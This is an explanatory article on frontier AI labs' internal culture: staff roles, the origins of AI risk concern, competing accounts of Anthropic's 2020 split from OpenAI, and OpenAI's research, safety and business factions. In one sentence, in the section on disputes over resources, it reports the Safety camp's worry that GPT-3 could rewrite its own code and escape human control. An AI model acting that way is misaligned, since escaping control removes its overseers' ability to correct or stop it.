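# How outsiders describe the internal culture of frontier AI labs

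## Who works at a frontier AI lab, and who describes it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, the part of Google that makes Gemini. Lists of the others vary by source and date. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in August 2024, added Meta to the leaders and named France's Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI as contenders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, covers all six and three Chinese companies: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists xAI under its new name, SpaceXAI. Most writing about life inside the labs covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

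The word "lab" is a holdover from these companies' early years. Many began as idealistic research groups with a scientific culture that prized openness, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. They are now large businesses. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it had more than 5,000 staff when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

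### What the staff do

Research staff design, train and study the models. They run experiments, read the results and keep very large numbers of chips busy. In *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary, a venture capitalist who invests in AI likens the work to a scientist's rather than a craftsperson's because it requires deep mathematics, close knowledge of the hardware, and the management of clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The job titles are "research scientist", "research engineer" or "member of technical staff", but the line between scientist and engineer means little. Anthropic tells applicants in *Shape how AI meets the world* that its engineers do lots of research, its researchers do lots of engineering, and all its papers have engineers as authors.

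People who can build frontier models are scarce and hard to replace, so their employers have to listen to them. One technologist told the investor at Brookings that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Standout researchers could then earn $5 million a year or more. According to Curi, competition for hires in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions.

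Commercial staff turn models into revenue through product management, sales, marketing, customer support and finance. *Lead Counsel, Product and IP* on hotfix.jobs includes a one-line summary of an Anthropic vacancy for an account manager who gets fast-growing start-ups to use more of the company's AI and keeps them from leaving. Almost any seller of business software could use that wording, but the amounts Anthropic's customers pay are less ordinary. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that nearly 2,000 customers pay the company at least $1 million a year, and 250 pay at least $10 million.

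Policy staff deal with governments. One policy job advertised by Anthropic involves representing the company before standards bodies and regulators, explaining technical results in terms officials can use, and deciding how to present each major model in light of the company's voluntary commitments. In spring 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* listed vacancies for separate state and local affairs leads in the American Midwest, Northeast, South and West.

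"Safety staff" covers two rather different jobs. Some research alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and their week looks like any other researcher's. Others work on safeguards, stopping misuse of products already on sale. The duties in a safeguards listing on The Rundown AI, a jobs board, are enforcing the rules on use, building automated systems that catch violations, and reviewing flagged content, some of it psychologically disturbing. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* is a listing for a manager who, before a launch, links the research, product and safety teams with the team that runs the finished model for customers.

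Some jobs are hard to classify as safety, policy or business. Anthropic has advertised for a manager on its safeguards team who would maintain the public rules on what customers may do with Claude and help sales and legal staff look after large customers. The labs also hire economists, communications managers and people to build data centres, but few accounts of lab culture mention them.

### Why a company that sells AI employs people who fear it

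The leading labs say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces both the enthusiasm for AGI and the fear of it to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list. Its members included Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the most prominent person warning that AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky at first wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to design a benevolent one, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. The forum LessWrong grew out of his blog, and for years it was the main place where people took AGI seriously.

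They worried about existential risk, often shortened to "x-risk", which is the risk that something, here advanced AI, kills humanity or permanently ruins its future. The meaning of "AI safety" has shifted accordingly. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), the phrase once referred to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. It now means work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including extinction, and also the community of people who do or fund that work.

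Much of the money came through effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It first focused on global poverty, but by 2019 its leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the century, reasoning that extinction would prevent all future lives as well as end the present ones. The largest funder associated with the movement is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and has since given more than $530 million to the cause, according to Justen, whose employer Coefficient funds.

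People who feared AGI, or feared who would build it, then helped start the companies now building it. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders, Legg and Demis Hassabis, to the investor Peter Thiel, who put money in within weeks. Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 to stop Hassabis from creating an "AGI dictatorship", a phrase Justen quotes. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, reportedly because they did not trust its leaders on safety.

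People who worry about AI stay at these companies because they believe somebody will build AGI regardless, so it is better for careful people to be at the front. Only there can they test safety methods on the most powerful models, make commitments that rivals feel pressure to match, and warn governments with authority. Anthropic has called this a "race to the top". There is some evidence that rivals do match such commitments. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", its rules for handling the dangers of more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind set up comparable schemes within about a year. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80,000 Hours says Anthropic's policy seems to have influenced the other two.

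Staying at the frontier costs a great deal of money, which is the argument for having a sales force. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes joining the company in a junior role in late 2022, hoping to shape how it used its models for good, and finding most of the decisions already made. Anthropic would pursue dull uses such as automating customer support because the revenue would help it raise more money, which would pay for bigger models and more research. On this reasoning the business is a means to the research, though a business that large may become an end in itself.

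The main objection to working at a lab is that nearly every job there, including sales and fundraising, helps the company build powerful systems sooner, which leaves everyone less time to make them safe. 80,000 Hours agrees that this is a very strong argument but doesn't tell worried readers to stay away, partly because some jobs reduce risk more than they add to it, and partly because an unusually responsible company that moves fast might keep out a reckless one. The second reason holds only if such a company exists. A commenter on *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, a LessWrong post, worries that staff at so many labs each believe theirs would use power better than its replacement, which can't be true of all of them. Justen reports that many in Yudkowsky's circle consider Anthropic hypocritical.

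### The three-part picture and its rivals

Some people join labs for other reasons. Vendrov remembers a lunch at which someone remarked that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on.

Outsiders often generalize from moments like that one. Someone who holds the three-part picture would describe a lab roughly like this. The researchers are there because the problems are fascinating and the pay is extraordinary. The commercial staff came later, many of them from other technology companies, and they think about customers and the share price. A small leadership core, mostly founders, sits above both groups. These leaders have believed for many years that AI could end humanity, and they build it because they trust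 nobody else to. They knew one another long before there was anything to sell, through the same forums and funders and sometimes through family. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, for example, are brother and sister.

The picture is appealing because it would explain why a company that sells to half of the Fortune 500 also warns investors, in its prospectus, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It would also explain why Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei endorsed the 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". At Anthropic, the core also has a legal form. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate body with no financial stake in the company, the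 Long-Term Benefit Trust, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors.

But the picture bundles together four claims, and they need separate evidence:

1. Staff fall into distinct groups.
2. The groups believe different things about AI.
3. The leaders are the worried ones.
4. The leaders are socially close.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. A lab might have sharply separate departments whose members all think alike, or leaders who share a fear but barely know one another. The first two claims are easy to confuse because some accounts sort people by job and others by motive. The headline on Nolan's article lists "True believers, Effective Altruists, and IPO hopefuls", and a salesperson could be any of the three. The three-part picture is accurate only if people's jobs roughly match their motives.

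The third claim is the most contentious because it combines two claims, that leaders worry and that other people worry less. One commenter on *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* accepts both as fact, and is baffled that lab heads talk publicly of human extinction while most of their own employees don't take them seriously. Curi describes nearly the reverse, with elite researchers challenging their executives over safety and regulation, and sometimes winning.

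Three competing explanations of the labs' culture each include some of the four claims and leave out others. The first is that a lab is a set of rival camps, with research, safety and business competing for money, computing power and control of decisions. The second is that worried leaders have the most influence, and shape everyone else's outlook through hiring and constant attention. Fortune reported that Dario Amodei told an interviewer he spends a third of his time, maybe 40%, on Anthropic's culture. The third is that the labs have become ordinary technology companies, where for most of the staff "their job is just a job", as an OpenAI employee who posts as leogao puts it.

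The views differ most clearly on who is worried and on which side wins when safety and business conflict. If the camps are real, worry should cluster in particular teams, and the outcome of a dispute should depend on which team has more leverage at the time. If the leaders are worried, they should at least sometimes give up revenue for safety without pressure from staff. If the labs are ordinary companies, the business side should usually win, whatever the founders say in public. The views also differ on whether the leaders form a single social circle, and on whether a description drawn from OpenAI and Anthropic fits Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

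### Where the descriptions come from

Nobody outside the labs can watch these disputes directly, so the evidence is of several kinds:

- **Reporting.** Journalists interview current and former staff, usually without naming them, and sometimes work from public records, as Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, did with political donations.
- **Books.** A book-length account can follow one company through several years and set its quarrels in order, though it begins to date as soon as it is printed.
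- **Memoirs.** Former employees write down what they saw, from wherever they happened to sit; Vendrov calls his own account "merely the experience of one guy in a junior role".
- **Court records.** Lawsuits bring out private messages and sworn testimony, from which each side's lawyers pick what helps their client.
- **Surveys.** A survey puts the same question to many people, so it can show how common a belief is in a way that no number of anecdotes can, provided that enough staff answer.
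- **Company documents.** Job postings, policies and share prospectuses show how a lab wants others to see it, which in the case of Anthropic's prospectus meant claiming a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, in the judgement of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

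## How far the accounts can be trusted: the 2020 split at OpenAI told by different sources

Reporters, former colleagues, company spokespeople and a witness under oath have all described the departure from OpenAI of the people who founded Anthropic. The sources broadly agree on what happened but disagree on why. The reasons matter because the founding of Anthropic is the best-known evidence that some leaders of AI labs put their fears ahead of their careers.

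### What nobody disputes

In December 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several close colleagues. They announced Anthropic the next year. In *The Atlantic*, Kevin Roose (2026) describes the last minutes of a video call for all OpenAI staff. Jack Clark, then head of policy, typed "I love you all" into the chat, and seven screens went black. OpenAI had removed the seven from the call, closed their email and chat accounts, and locked their laptops remotely.

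The split surprised neither side. Roose reports that the seven had been using a secret chat group to discuss which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they would need. They called the exit talks "The Divorce". The two sides discussed how many employees could go, how long each would avoid poaching the other's staff, who could keep internal research, and whether they could disparage each other in public.

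Accounts differ even on how many people left. Anthropic had seven co-founders, but Keach Hagey (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal*, counts the Amodeis and nearly a dozen others, and Tech Brew (2026) counts the Amodeis and roughly 14 senior researchers. The counts probably differ because some people followed a few weeks later and the writers stopped counting at different points.

All the main accounts also agree that Amodei had stopped trusting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

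### The Microsoft deal

The journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) treats Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 as one of the main causes of the split. In Hao's account, the terms Altman had promised Microsoft alarmed Amodei, and so did Altman's lack of openness about them. Amodei also thought Altman told people whatever would win their agreement, and that they discovered the truth too late. This habit is common among executives, but Amodei saw it as a threat to humanity because he took seriously the possibility that AI could devastate civilization.

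Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that his group did not leave OpenAI because of the Microsoft deal. He also denied that they left because they disliked commercialization, since he had helped to build and commercialize GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. He said what mattered was how a company built and commercialized such models.

Some details in Roose's article help reconcile the two accounts. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safer AGI project and help it instead. The most likely way to keep that promise was to let the other project acquire OpenAI, so Amodei insisted that Microsoft have no veto over an acquisition. Altman told him Microsoft wouldn't agree. Roose lists this among the times Amodei believed Altman had misled him. Another was during the private testing of GPT-3, when Amodei asked for the list of approved customers,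 received one, and later said he had found a longer one. Amodei could therefore deny leaving over the deal even if the negotiations had helped convince him that he couldn't believe Altman.

A former OpenAI leader remembers the same negotiations very differently. In The Information's *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, 2026), this person claims that the safety team delayed the investment by several months because it was concerned that GPT-3, which nobody had trained yet, might turn out to be AGI. "The safety team felt like a priesthood," the person said. In Hao's version, Altman kept Amodei uninformed about the deal, while in this one Amodei's allies could delay it for months. Both may be true of different stages, but a reader of only one account would misjudge the balance of power at OpenAI.

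### The plan to sell AGI to governments

Roose traces the distrust to 2017, when OpenAI was looking for new money as Elon Musk, its main backer, withdrew. Hagey dates the first tension to 2016, but she also describes a fundraising idea from the following year. According to her, an adviser hired by Amodei gave a presentation on how OpenAI might help AI companies, and eventually governments, to coordinate. This led Greg Brockman, a co-founder, to think that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. He had in mind the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

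Five people told Roose about what they called the "Countries Plan". In his version, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had worked out an auction in which governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future technology. They reasoned that governments would eventually seize AGI from any private company, so OpenAI might as well sell it first and use the money. An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

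In a December 2017 email to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives, Amodei wrote that the plan would worsen an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities, and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. The email is strong evidence that he objected at the time, on grounds much like the ones he gives today, and didn't invent the worry later to help sell Anthropic. It is weaker evidence of what Brockman and Sutskever intended, because Amodei was describing a proposal he hated. Hagey writes that people at OpenAI "briefly batted around" the idea, and different people could honestly remember the same discussion as a loose brainstorm or a betrayal.

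### Safety or power

Several former employees told Nolan that the group left primarily because OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and weren't trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei played a part.

Hagey writes much more about the personal conflict. After Musk left in early 2018, Dario Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman did. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job. Later Brockman wanted to join the research on language models, and the Amodeis kept him out. At a staff meeting, Dario said that Alec Radford, whose work had started the project, didn't want to work with Brockman, which mortified Radford.

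Other disputes were about status. Amodei was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were meeting Barack Obama without him, and he told people that Altman played down his contributions. In November 2019 Altman told the board that Amodei would become vice president of research and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Altman wrote, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". The truce lasted a few months, until Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him, and said another executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

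Principle and ego are hard to separate in these accounts, because someone who expects AGI to decide humanity's future will see who runs the company as a safety question. When Altman went to Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman. Either ambition or fear might lead an executive to make those demands.

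Seven former colleagues told The Information that Amodei tried to gain more control over the technology OpenAI was building, and their account has the same difficulty. In 2018 he began pushing for research to be reviewed before publication, in case the results were dangerous for others to know. His teams kept many of their chat channels and much of their code private, at a company where people were used to sharing both. He also proposed that any government or company seeking access to AGI should have to respect democratic and human rights norms. Other leaders objected that OpenAI had no expertise in judging that, and the proposal failed. Colleagues outside his circle could see each of these actions as a grab for power, and some may have found it hard to see them any other way.

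The fights over credit are easier to interpret, because equal publicity for Amodei did nothing for safety. The personal grievances were real, and an account that mentions only safety is incomplete. But they don't show that safety was a pretext. Amodei objected to selling AGI and pushed for secrecy before the worst of the quarrels, and he was still arguing about the company's purpose as he left. In a memo from his final weeks, he contrasted "market companies", which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good companies", which do safety research and deal with AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. He also had a recruiting motive for making this case, since he was about to start a company and needed people to join it.

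### What each teller stood to gain

The split is part of Anthropic's marketing. Hagey reports that people inside the company describe its strategy as being the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and that Amodei has compared OpenAI and others to tobacco companies. The story helped with recruitment from the beginning. Someone who often talked to the co-founders early on told The Information that opposition to Altman was "an incredibly productive rallying cry". The story is now also tied to a great deal of money. In October 2026 Amanda Gerut reported in Fortune that the seven co-founders were splitting $200 billion almost evenly.

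Amodei's account has become harsher. In 2024 he told Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive and that it was better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. In June 2026 he told Emily Chang of Bloomberg that he had left because of distrust and dishonesty. He may have been polite in 2024, or two more years of rivalry may have changed how he remembered leaving. Roose reports that Amodei kept a record of apparent deceptions while he was still at OpenAI, which supports the first explanation.

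OpenAI's leaders have the opposite interest. If Amodei left because he wanted more power, Anthropic has less of a claim to be the responsible company. Some of Hagey's details seem to come from Brockman or people close to him. For example, she describes a 2016 conversation in which Amodei argued for telling the government about fast progress in AI before telling the public, and reports that Brockman privately came to see it as an early sign of the difference between the two companies. He may be right, but years of competing with Anthropic may have shaped his view.

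Writers have interests as well. Roose's article came out of the research for his book *The AGI Chronicles*, and a book benefits from scenes like the seven black screens. Hao has a thesis to argue. She told Scientific American in 2025 that she calls companies like OpenAI empires, and that the quest for AGI is "a faith-based idea". She doesn't believe AI will develop agency of its own. She writes in her book that the people who want to slow AI down and those who want to speed it up were both "preaching from the same bible", and she also divides OpenAI's staff into rival clans. Her thesis gives her no reason to flatter Amodei, so when she reports that he held his fears sincerely and that they helped cause the split, she is a better witness on that point than someone who shares those fears. Her comparison with religion is an interpretation, and readers can accept her reporting without it.

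### Who the sources were

| Account | Stated sources |
|---|---|
| Hao, 2025 | More than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, for the *Atlantic* article adapted from her book |
| Hagey, March 2026 | Current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders; no number |
| The Information, August 2026 | Seven former colleagues on Amodei's efforts to gain control; one former OpenAI leader on the Microsoft delay |
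| Roose, September 2026 | More than 150 people, with internal emails and chat logs; five people on the Countries Plan |
| Nolan, November 2026 | "Several" former employees on the split; three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic on its later culture |

The number of interviews and accounts is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the 150 people Roose interviewed can't have been present when executives discussed selling AGI. The five accounts also can't be counted as independent confirmations, because OpenAI had only about 60 employees in 2017 and the reporters have probably interviewed many of the same people. For example, a former colleague told *The Information* that Amodei used to retreat to the office library and calm himself down with YouTube videos, and the same story appeared three months later in a *New York Times* profile. The second report may have come from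 another witness or from the same one.

Most of the sources are anonymous. Reporters have good reason to offer anonymity, because many people with jobs or shares to lose would otherwise say nothing. But a reader can't tell whether "a person close to" Amodei is a friend, an investor or someone with a grudge against him.

Former employees also differ from the people who stay. The split sorted OpenAI's staff, at least roughly, by how much they trusted Altman. Accounts of the OpenAI of 2020 from Anthropic's early employees therefore come from people who chose to leave, while OpenAI's veterans, who chose not to follow Amodei, have their own slant on him. Hagey helps correct for this by using sources at both companies. People who shared Amodei's worries and stayed would be the most informative witnesses, but few of them appear by name.

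Access can also shape an account. Amodei met Alex Kantrowitz at Anthropic's offices for *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a 2025 profile that presents a personal tragedy as giving him direction. He refused to talk to *The New York Times*, so its reporters interviewed classmates, teachers, friends and colleagues. Their article describes an anxious test-taker who, as a student, seriously discussed how many chickens' lives were worth one human life. Both portraits may be accurate, but Amodei had a say only in the first.

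### What people were not free to say

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. They couldn't disclose that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within days the company dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises, except where the promise bound both sides.

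Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who said nothing bad about the company may have been content, or may have been protecting a large part of their savings. Accounts from before that date therefore probably understate the criticism, and later ones may seem to show that opinions suddenly soured, when people had only become free to talk. The 2024 release did not cover mutual non-disparagement agreements, and the 2020 group may have signed these, because disparagement was one of the subjects of their exit talks. Amodei does not seem to be bound by one, since he called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff, but less prominent leavers may be more careful.

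Court records get around some of these limits, since a subpoena overrides a promise of silence and witnesses testify under their own names. So far they add only a little about the split, because Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the company's founding promises and its turn toward profit, and the Amodeis come up only in passing. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever answered questions about a memo he had written for OpenAI's independent directors in 2023, shortly before the board dismissed Altman. In it he complained that Altman had failed to take a firm position when Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. That supports Hagey's picture of a struggle for control. But Sutskever was one of the two people Amodei had not wanted in charge, and he acknowledged that much of the memo relied on material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer,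 so parts of his account may be second-hand even though he testified under oath.

### Questions to ask of a claim about a lab's culture

- **Was the person there?** A safety researcher may know a great deal about the safety team and almost nothing about how the sales staff think.
- **When did they first say it?** An email from the week of an argument is better evidence than an interview after years of competition.
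- **How many people support this particular claim?** The total for the whole article doesn't answer that, and several witnesses may be repeating one story.
- **Does the claim help the person making it?** Praise from a rival and criticism from a loyal employee both deserve extra weight.
- **Who is missing, and could they speak if they wanted to?** Contracts, shares and friendships all keep people quiet.
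- **Which company was it, and in which year?** What was true of 60 people at OpenAI in 2017 may tell us very little about the thousands at Anthropic in 2026.

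## The view that labs are divided into rival camps of research, safety and business

In 2019 Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a message that reportedly called the factions inside the company "tribes". Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described it in *The Atlantic* in November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board dismissed him. OpenAI didn't start selling its first commercial product until June 2020, so the arrival of a sales department can't explain the divisions in 2019. Altman may have had his own reasons for using the word, since a divided company needs a leader who stands above the factions, but the staff he was writing to could judge for themselves whether it was accurate.

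In a passage that appears in The Week's *How OpenAI went from an altruistic nonprofit to typical Big Tech startup*, Hao and Warzel describe two sides. One, rooted in Silicon Valley's optimism about technology, wanted to commercialize quickly. The other feared that AI might end humanity and wanted extreme caution. The two had coexisted for years in a "tenuous equilibrium", which broke after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hao's *Empire of AI* describes three camps, which she calls clans.

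### What each camp wanted

According to the blog Intelligibberish (2026), the Exploratory Research camp wanted to advance the models' capabilities, the Safety camp wanted to prevent catastrophe, and the Startup camp wanted to turn the technology into products as fast as possible.

Hao says most about the Safety camp. Many of its members were early followers of effective altruism, and new ones kept arriving from online AI safety forums, where people urged readers to take jobs at the labs that most needed watching. In *Gods and Demons*, the chapter of her book on this movement, Hao explains the vocabulary these recruits brought with them. A person's "timeline" is how soon they expect AGI, and their "p(doom)" is the probability they give to AGI ending in catastrophe. They also worried about "acceleration risk", the chance that one lab's advance would set off a race. They complained that the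 business side took work they had done for safety and used it for the opposite purpose, and many of them blamed Altman personally.

The Startup camp took its habits from the places its leaders had worked. Altman had run Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and brought with him the belief that a young company has to move faster than its competitors. Greg Brockman had been one of the first employees of the payments company Stripe. The camp's great fear was running out of money. According to Big Think, which interviewed Hao about the book, Altman's side held that OpenAI could pay for AGI only by becoming a business. The camp also resented the handling of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous to release. Outsiders accused the company of a publicity stunt, which embarrassed even those who had never wanted to hold the model back.

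The Exploratory Research camp is much harder to make out. Hao reports that many OpenAI researchers thought it absurd to train a language model on ten thousand chips at once, and that some argued it would be more measured and scientific to grow the models gradually. That may be the closest any account comes to the camp's own view. Most other accounts leave it out. A review on Mal Warwick on Books identifies two clans in Hao's book, and Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) sets "scholar-engineers", who believe AI has vast powers and massive risks, against the entrepreneurs and investors who fund and deploy it. That division treats the researchers and the safety staff as the same people. Perhaps so many accounts omit the research camp because its members wanted to be left alone with their experiments and sided with whoever would let them run more.

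Soon after the *Atlantic* article, Hao gave a simpler reason for the split in *The Saga at OpenAI*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). OpenAI was a non-profit that owned a profit-making company, and each half attracted different recruits. Some joined because they loved building products, and others because they believed that the non-profit could stop the company from selling them if necessary.

### How the business camp got a department

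OpenAI's first product began as a convenience for its researchers, according to an employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. The Oxford doctoral thesis draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021. Staff had already been playing with GPT-2 as a chatbot in the company's messaging system. Around January 2020, some researchers proposed a proper internal service for its much larger successor, GPT-3, so that more colleagues would try the big models and everyone would learn more about them. "I don't think [it] even started as a commercial thing," Cameron said. Then people noticed that it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested the year before, and showing that OpenAI could make money would help that relationship.

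In June 2020 OpenAI opened the service to outside customers as an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to the model on OpenAI's machines and get text back. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Hao's book, reports that OpenAI's leaders took the API's success as a sign that they should commercialize their large models. It adds that in 2021 they introduced Codex, which writes computer code, with Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, and that Codex earned Microsoft money.

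In 2019 the Startup camp was an attitude common among people who had worked in start-ups. It later became, in effect, the Applied division, which built and sold the products and had its own managers, budget, customers and jobs to fill. The division grew fast after ChatGPT. Goldman (2024) reports in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that hundreds of people joined OpenAI in the following year and a half, many of them from product, sales and marketing. Earlier staff had come from AI research or the safety community to work at what was then a non-commercial laboratory.

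### How a belief becomes a dispute over resources

Colleagues can disagree for years about whether AI will kill everyone and stay on good terms. Conflict starts when they both need something that only one of them can have. At OpenAI, those things were computing power, release dates, publications and revenue.

In 2019 Microsoft was preparing to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand of the best chips then available for training AI. Researchers at top universities considered ten a luxury. Dario Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand at once to train GPT-3. Choosing a training run of that size meant leaving very little computing power for other projects while it lasted.

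The same contest came back on a larger scale in July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but Fortune (2024) reported that the team never got it. OpenAI also needed chips to run ChatGPT for an enormous public, so giving chips to safety research meant slower service or a later model. Someone who expects superhuman AI in a few years will think that a trivial sacrifice, while someone who thinks the danger is remote will think a fifth is extravagant. The argument can turn bitter even when both sides act in good faith, and an explicit promise makes it worse because the losers then feel cheated as well as outvoted.

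A company can delay releasing a model, but withdrawing it is hard once customers depend on it. OpenAI's Safety camp objected to the GPT-3 API because the model was good at writing code, and they worried that it might rewrite its own code and escape human control. OpenAI released the API anyway. The Safety camp kept asking for tighter limits but mostly failed to get them.

Hao told Hendrix that the two factions polarized rapidly as ChatGPT grew. The product soon had 100 million users, which the commercial side took as proof of how much people wanted it. The other side saw that some of those users were using it in ways nobody had foreseen, some of them abusive, and concluded that they had been right all along. Staffing was also a problem, regardless of anyone's views about AGI. According to Intelligibberish, the team responsible for catching misuse had barely a dozen people when ChatGPT became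 popular.

AI researchers build their reputations on papers, and Shevlane notes that corporate labs sometimes consider scientists' papers when deciding on promotions. Someone who fears an AI race sees the same papers as instructions for competitors, while people selling a product want as much attention as possible.

These tensions were greatest over GPT-3. The researchers delayed their paper by some months, partly out of concern about AGI, and Cameron remembered the strain of waiting while another lab might publish first. They deliberately made the paper boring, filling it with graphs and analysis and giving little space to examples of the model's writing. They also published no blog post. A few weeks later their company launched the API, which needed customers, and in July the first users began to show off what the model could do. Searches for "GPT-3" peaked nearly two months after the paper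 appeared. Shevlane calls it a great irony that GPT-3 became one of the most hyped AI systems ever.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on the risks of AGI, said that by 2024 the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish. He described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about those risks. If he is right, the business side had taken over decisions about what to publish, which the Safety camp had once used for its own ends.

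Every camp needs chips, and once donations can't cover the bill, the money has to come from customers and investors. Research and safety work then both depend on the sales team's results. The business camp can truthfully say that everyone else's work depends on the money it brings in, and a good year lets it hire more people who see things the same way. Decisions about computing power, release dates and publications could go to any camp on a given day, but a growing business keeps strengthening the business camp.

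The camps did not line up the same way on every question. Selling access through an API gave OpenAI revenue and also let it vet developers, monitor their use and cut off anyone who broke the rules, which it could not have done with a downloadable model. Shevlane interprets this as a case where preventing misuse and making money favored the same choice. Secrecy could also serve both safety and business. Altman argued at one point that OpenAI should restrict its publications because the models were becoming dangerous, and SuperSummary points out that this was convenient whether or not he believed it. On openness, then, Safety and Startup could both oppose the researchers who wanted to share their work.

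### What the camps agree on

Hao thinks the fight between the camps conceals how much they have in common. People in Silicon Valley call the two sides "Doomers", who fear AGI will destroy humanity, and "Boomers", who think it will bring abundance and want it soon. Neither side at OpenAI was proposing to stop developing AGI. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao argues that both see AGI as nearly inevitable, care mainly about the distant future, and claim the moral authority to keep the technology in the hands of people like themselves.

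Her best example is OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. She told Big Think that it took her a long time to see the episode as the first clash between Doomers and Boomers inside the company. The Doomers were leading the project, and they planned to advance quickly but release nothing, which would buy time to make the model safe. Amodei made the same case for GPT-3, telling colleagues that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as it could and then not release it immediately. Altman agreed about scaling quickly but disagreed about how long to withhold the finished model.

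To outsiders, the agreement between the camps could look more important than their dispute. Connor Leahy, a researcher who worries about AGI, told Shevlane that before GPT-3 most people in the field thought it was silly to keep making models bigger, and that this had usefully slowed things down. OpenAI, he said, "just torched all of that". It hardly mattered to his criticism which camp was responsible.

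This is partly right, but some of the agreement comes from who takes the job. A person who believes that nobody should build AGI is unlikely to apply to OpenAI and probably wouldn't stay long if they joined, so a large faction opposed to the company's purpose would be surprising. Hao also doesn't claim that the quarrel is staged. She first assumed that talk of doom and utopia was a story told to gain power, but changed her mind after meeting people whose voices trembled as they described AI killing their families.

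Whether the agreement makes the quarrel unimportant depends on a question that journalists can't answer by reporting. Hao, who doesn't expect AI ever to act on its own, would rather people talked about the harm she sees now, such as the Kenyan workers who read violent and sexual text for a few dollars an hour so that OpenAI could build its content filters. If she is right, a dispute over whether to release a model this year or next is mostly a distraction. But the dispute is about what matters most if the Safety camp is right, because the time between building a dangerous system and releasing it may then be the only time anyone has to fix it.

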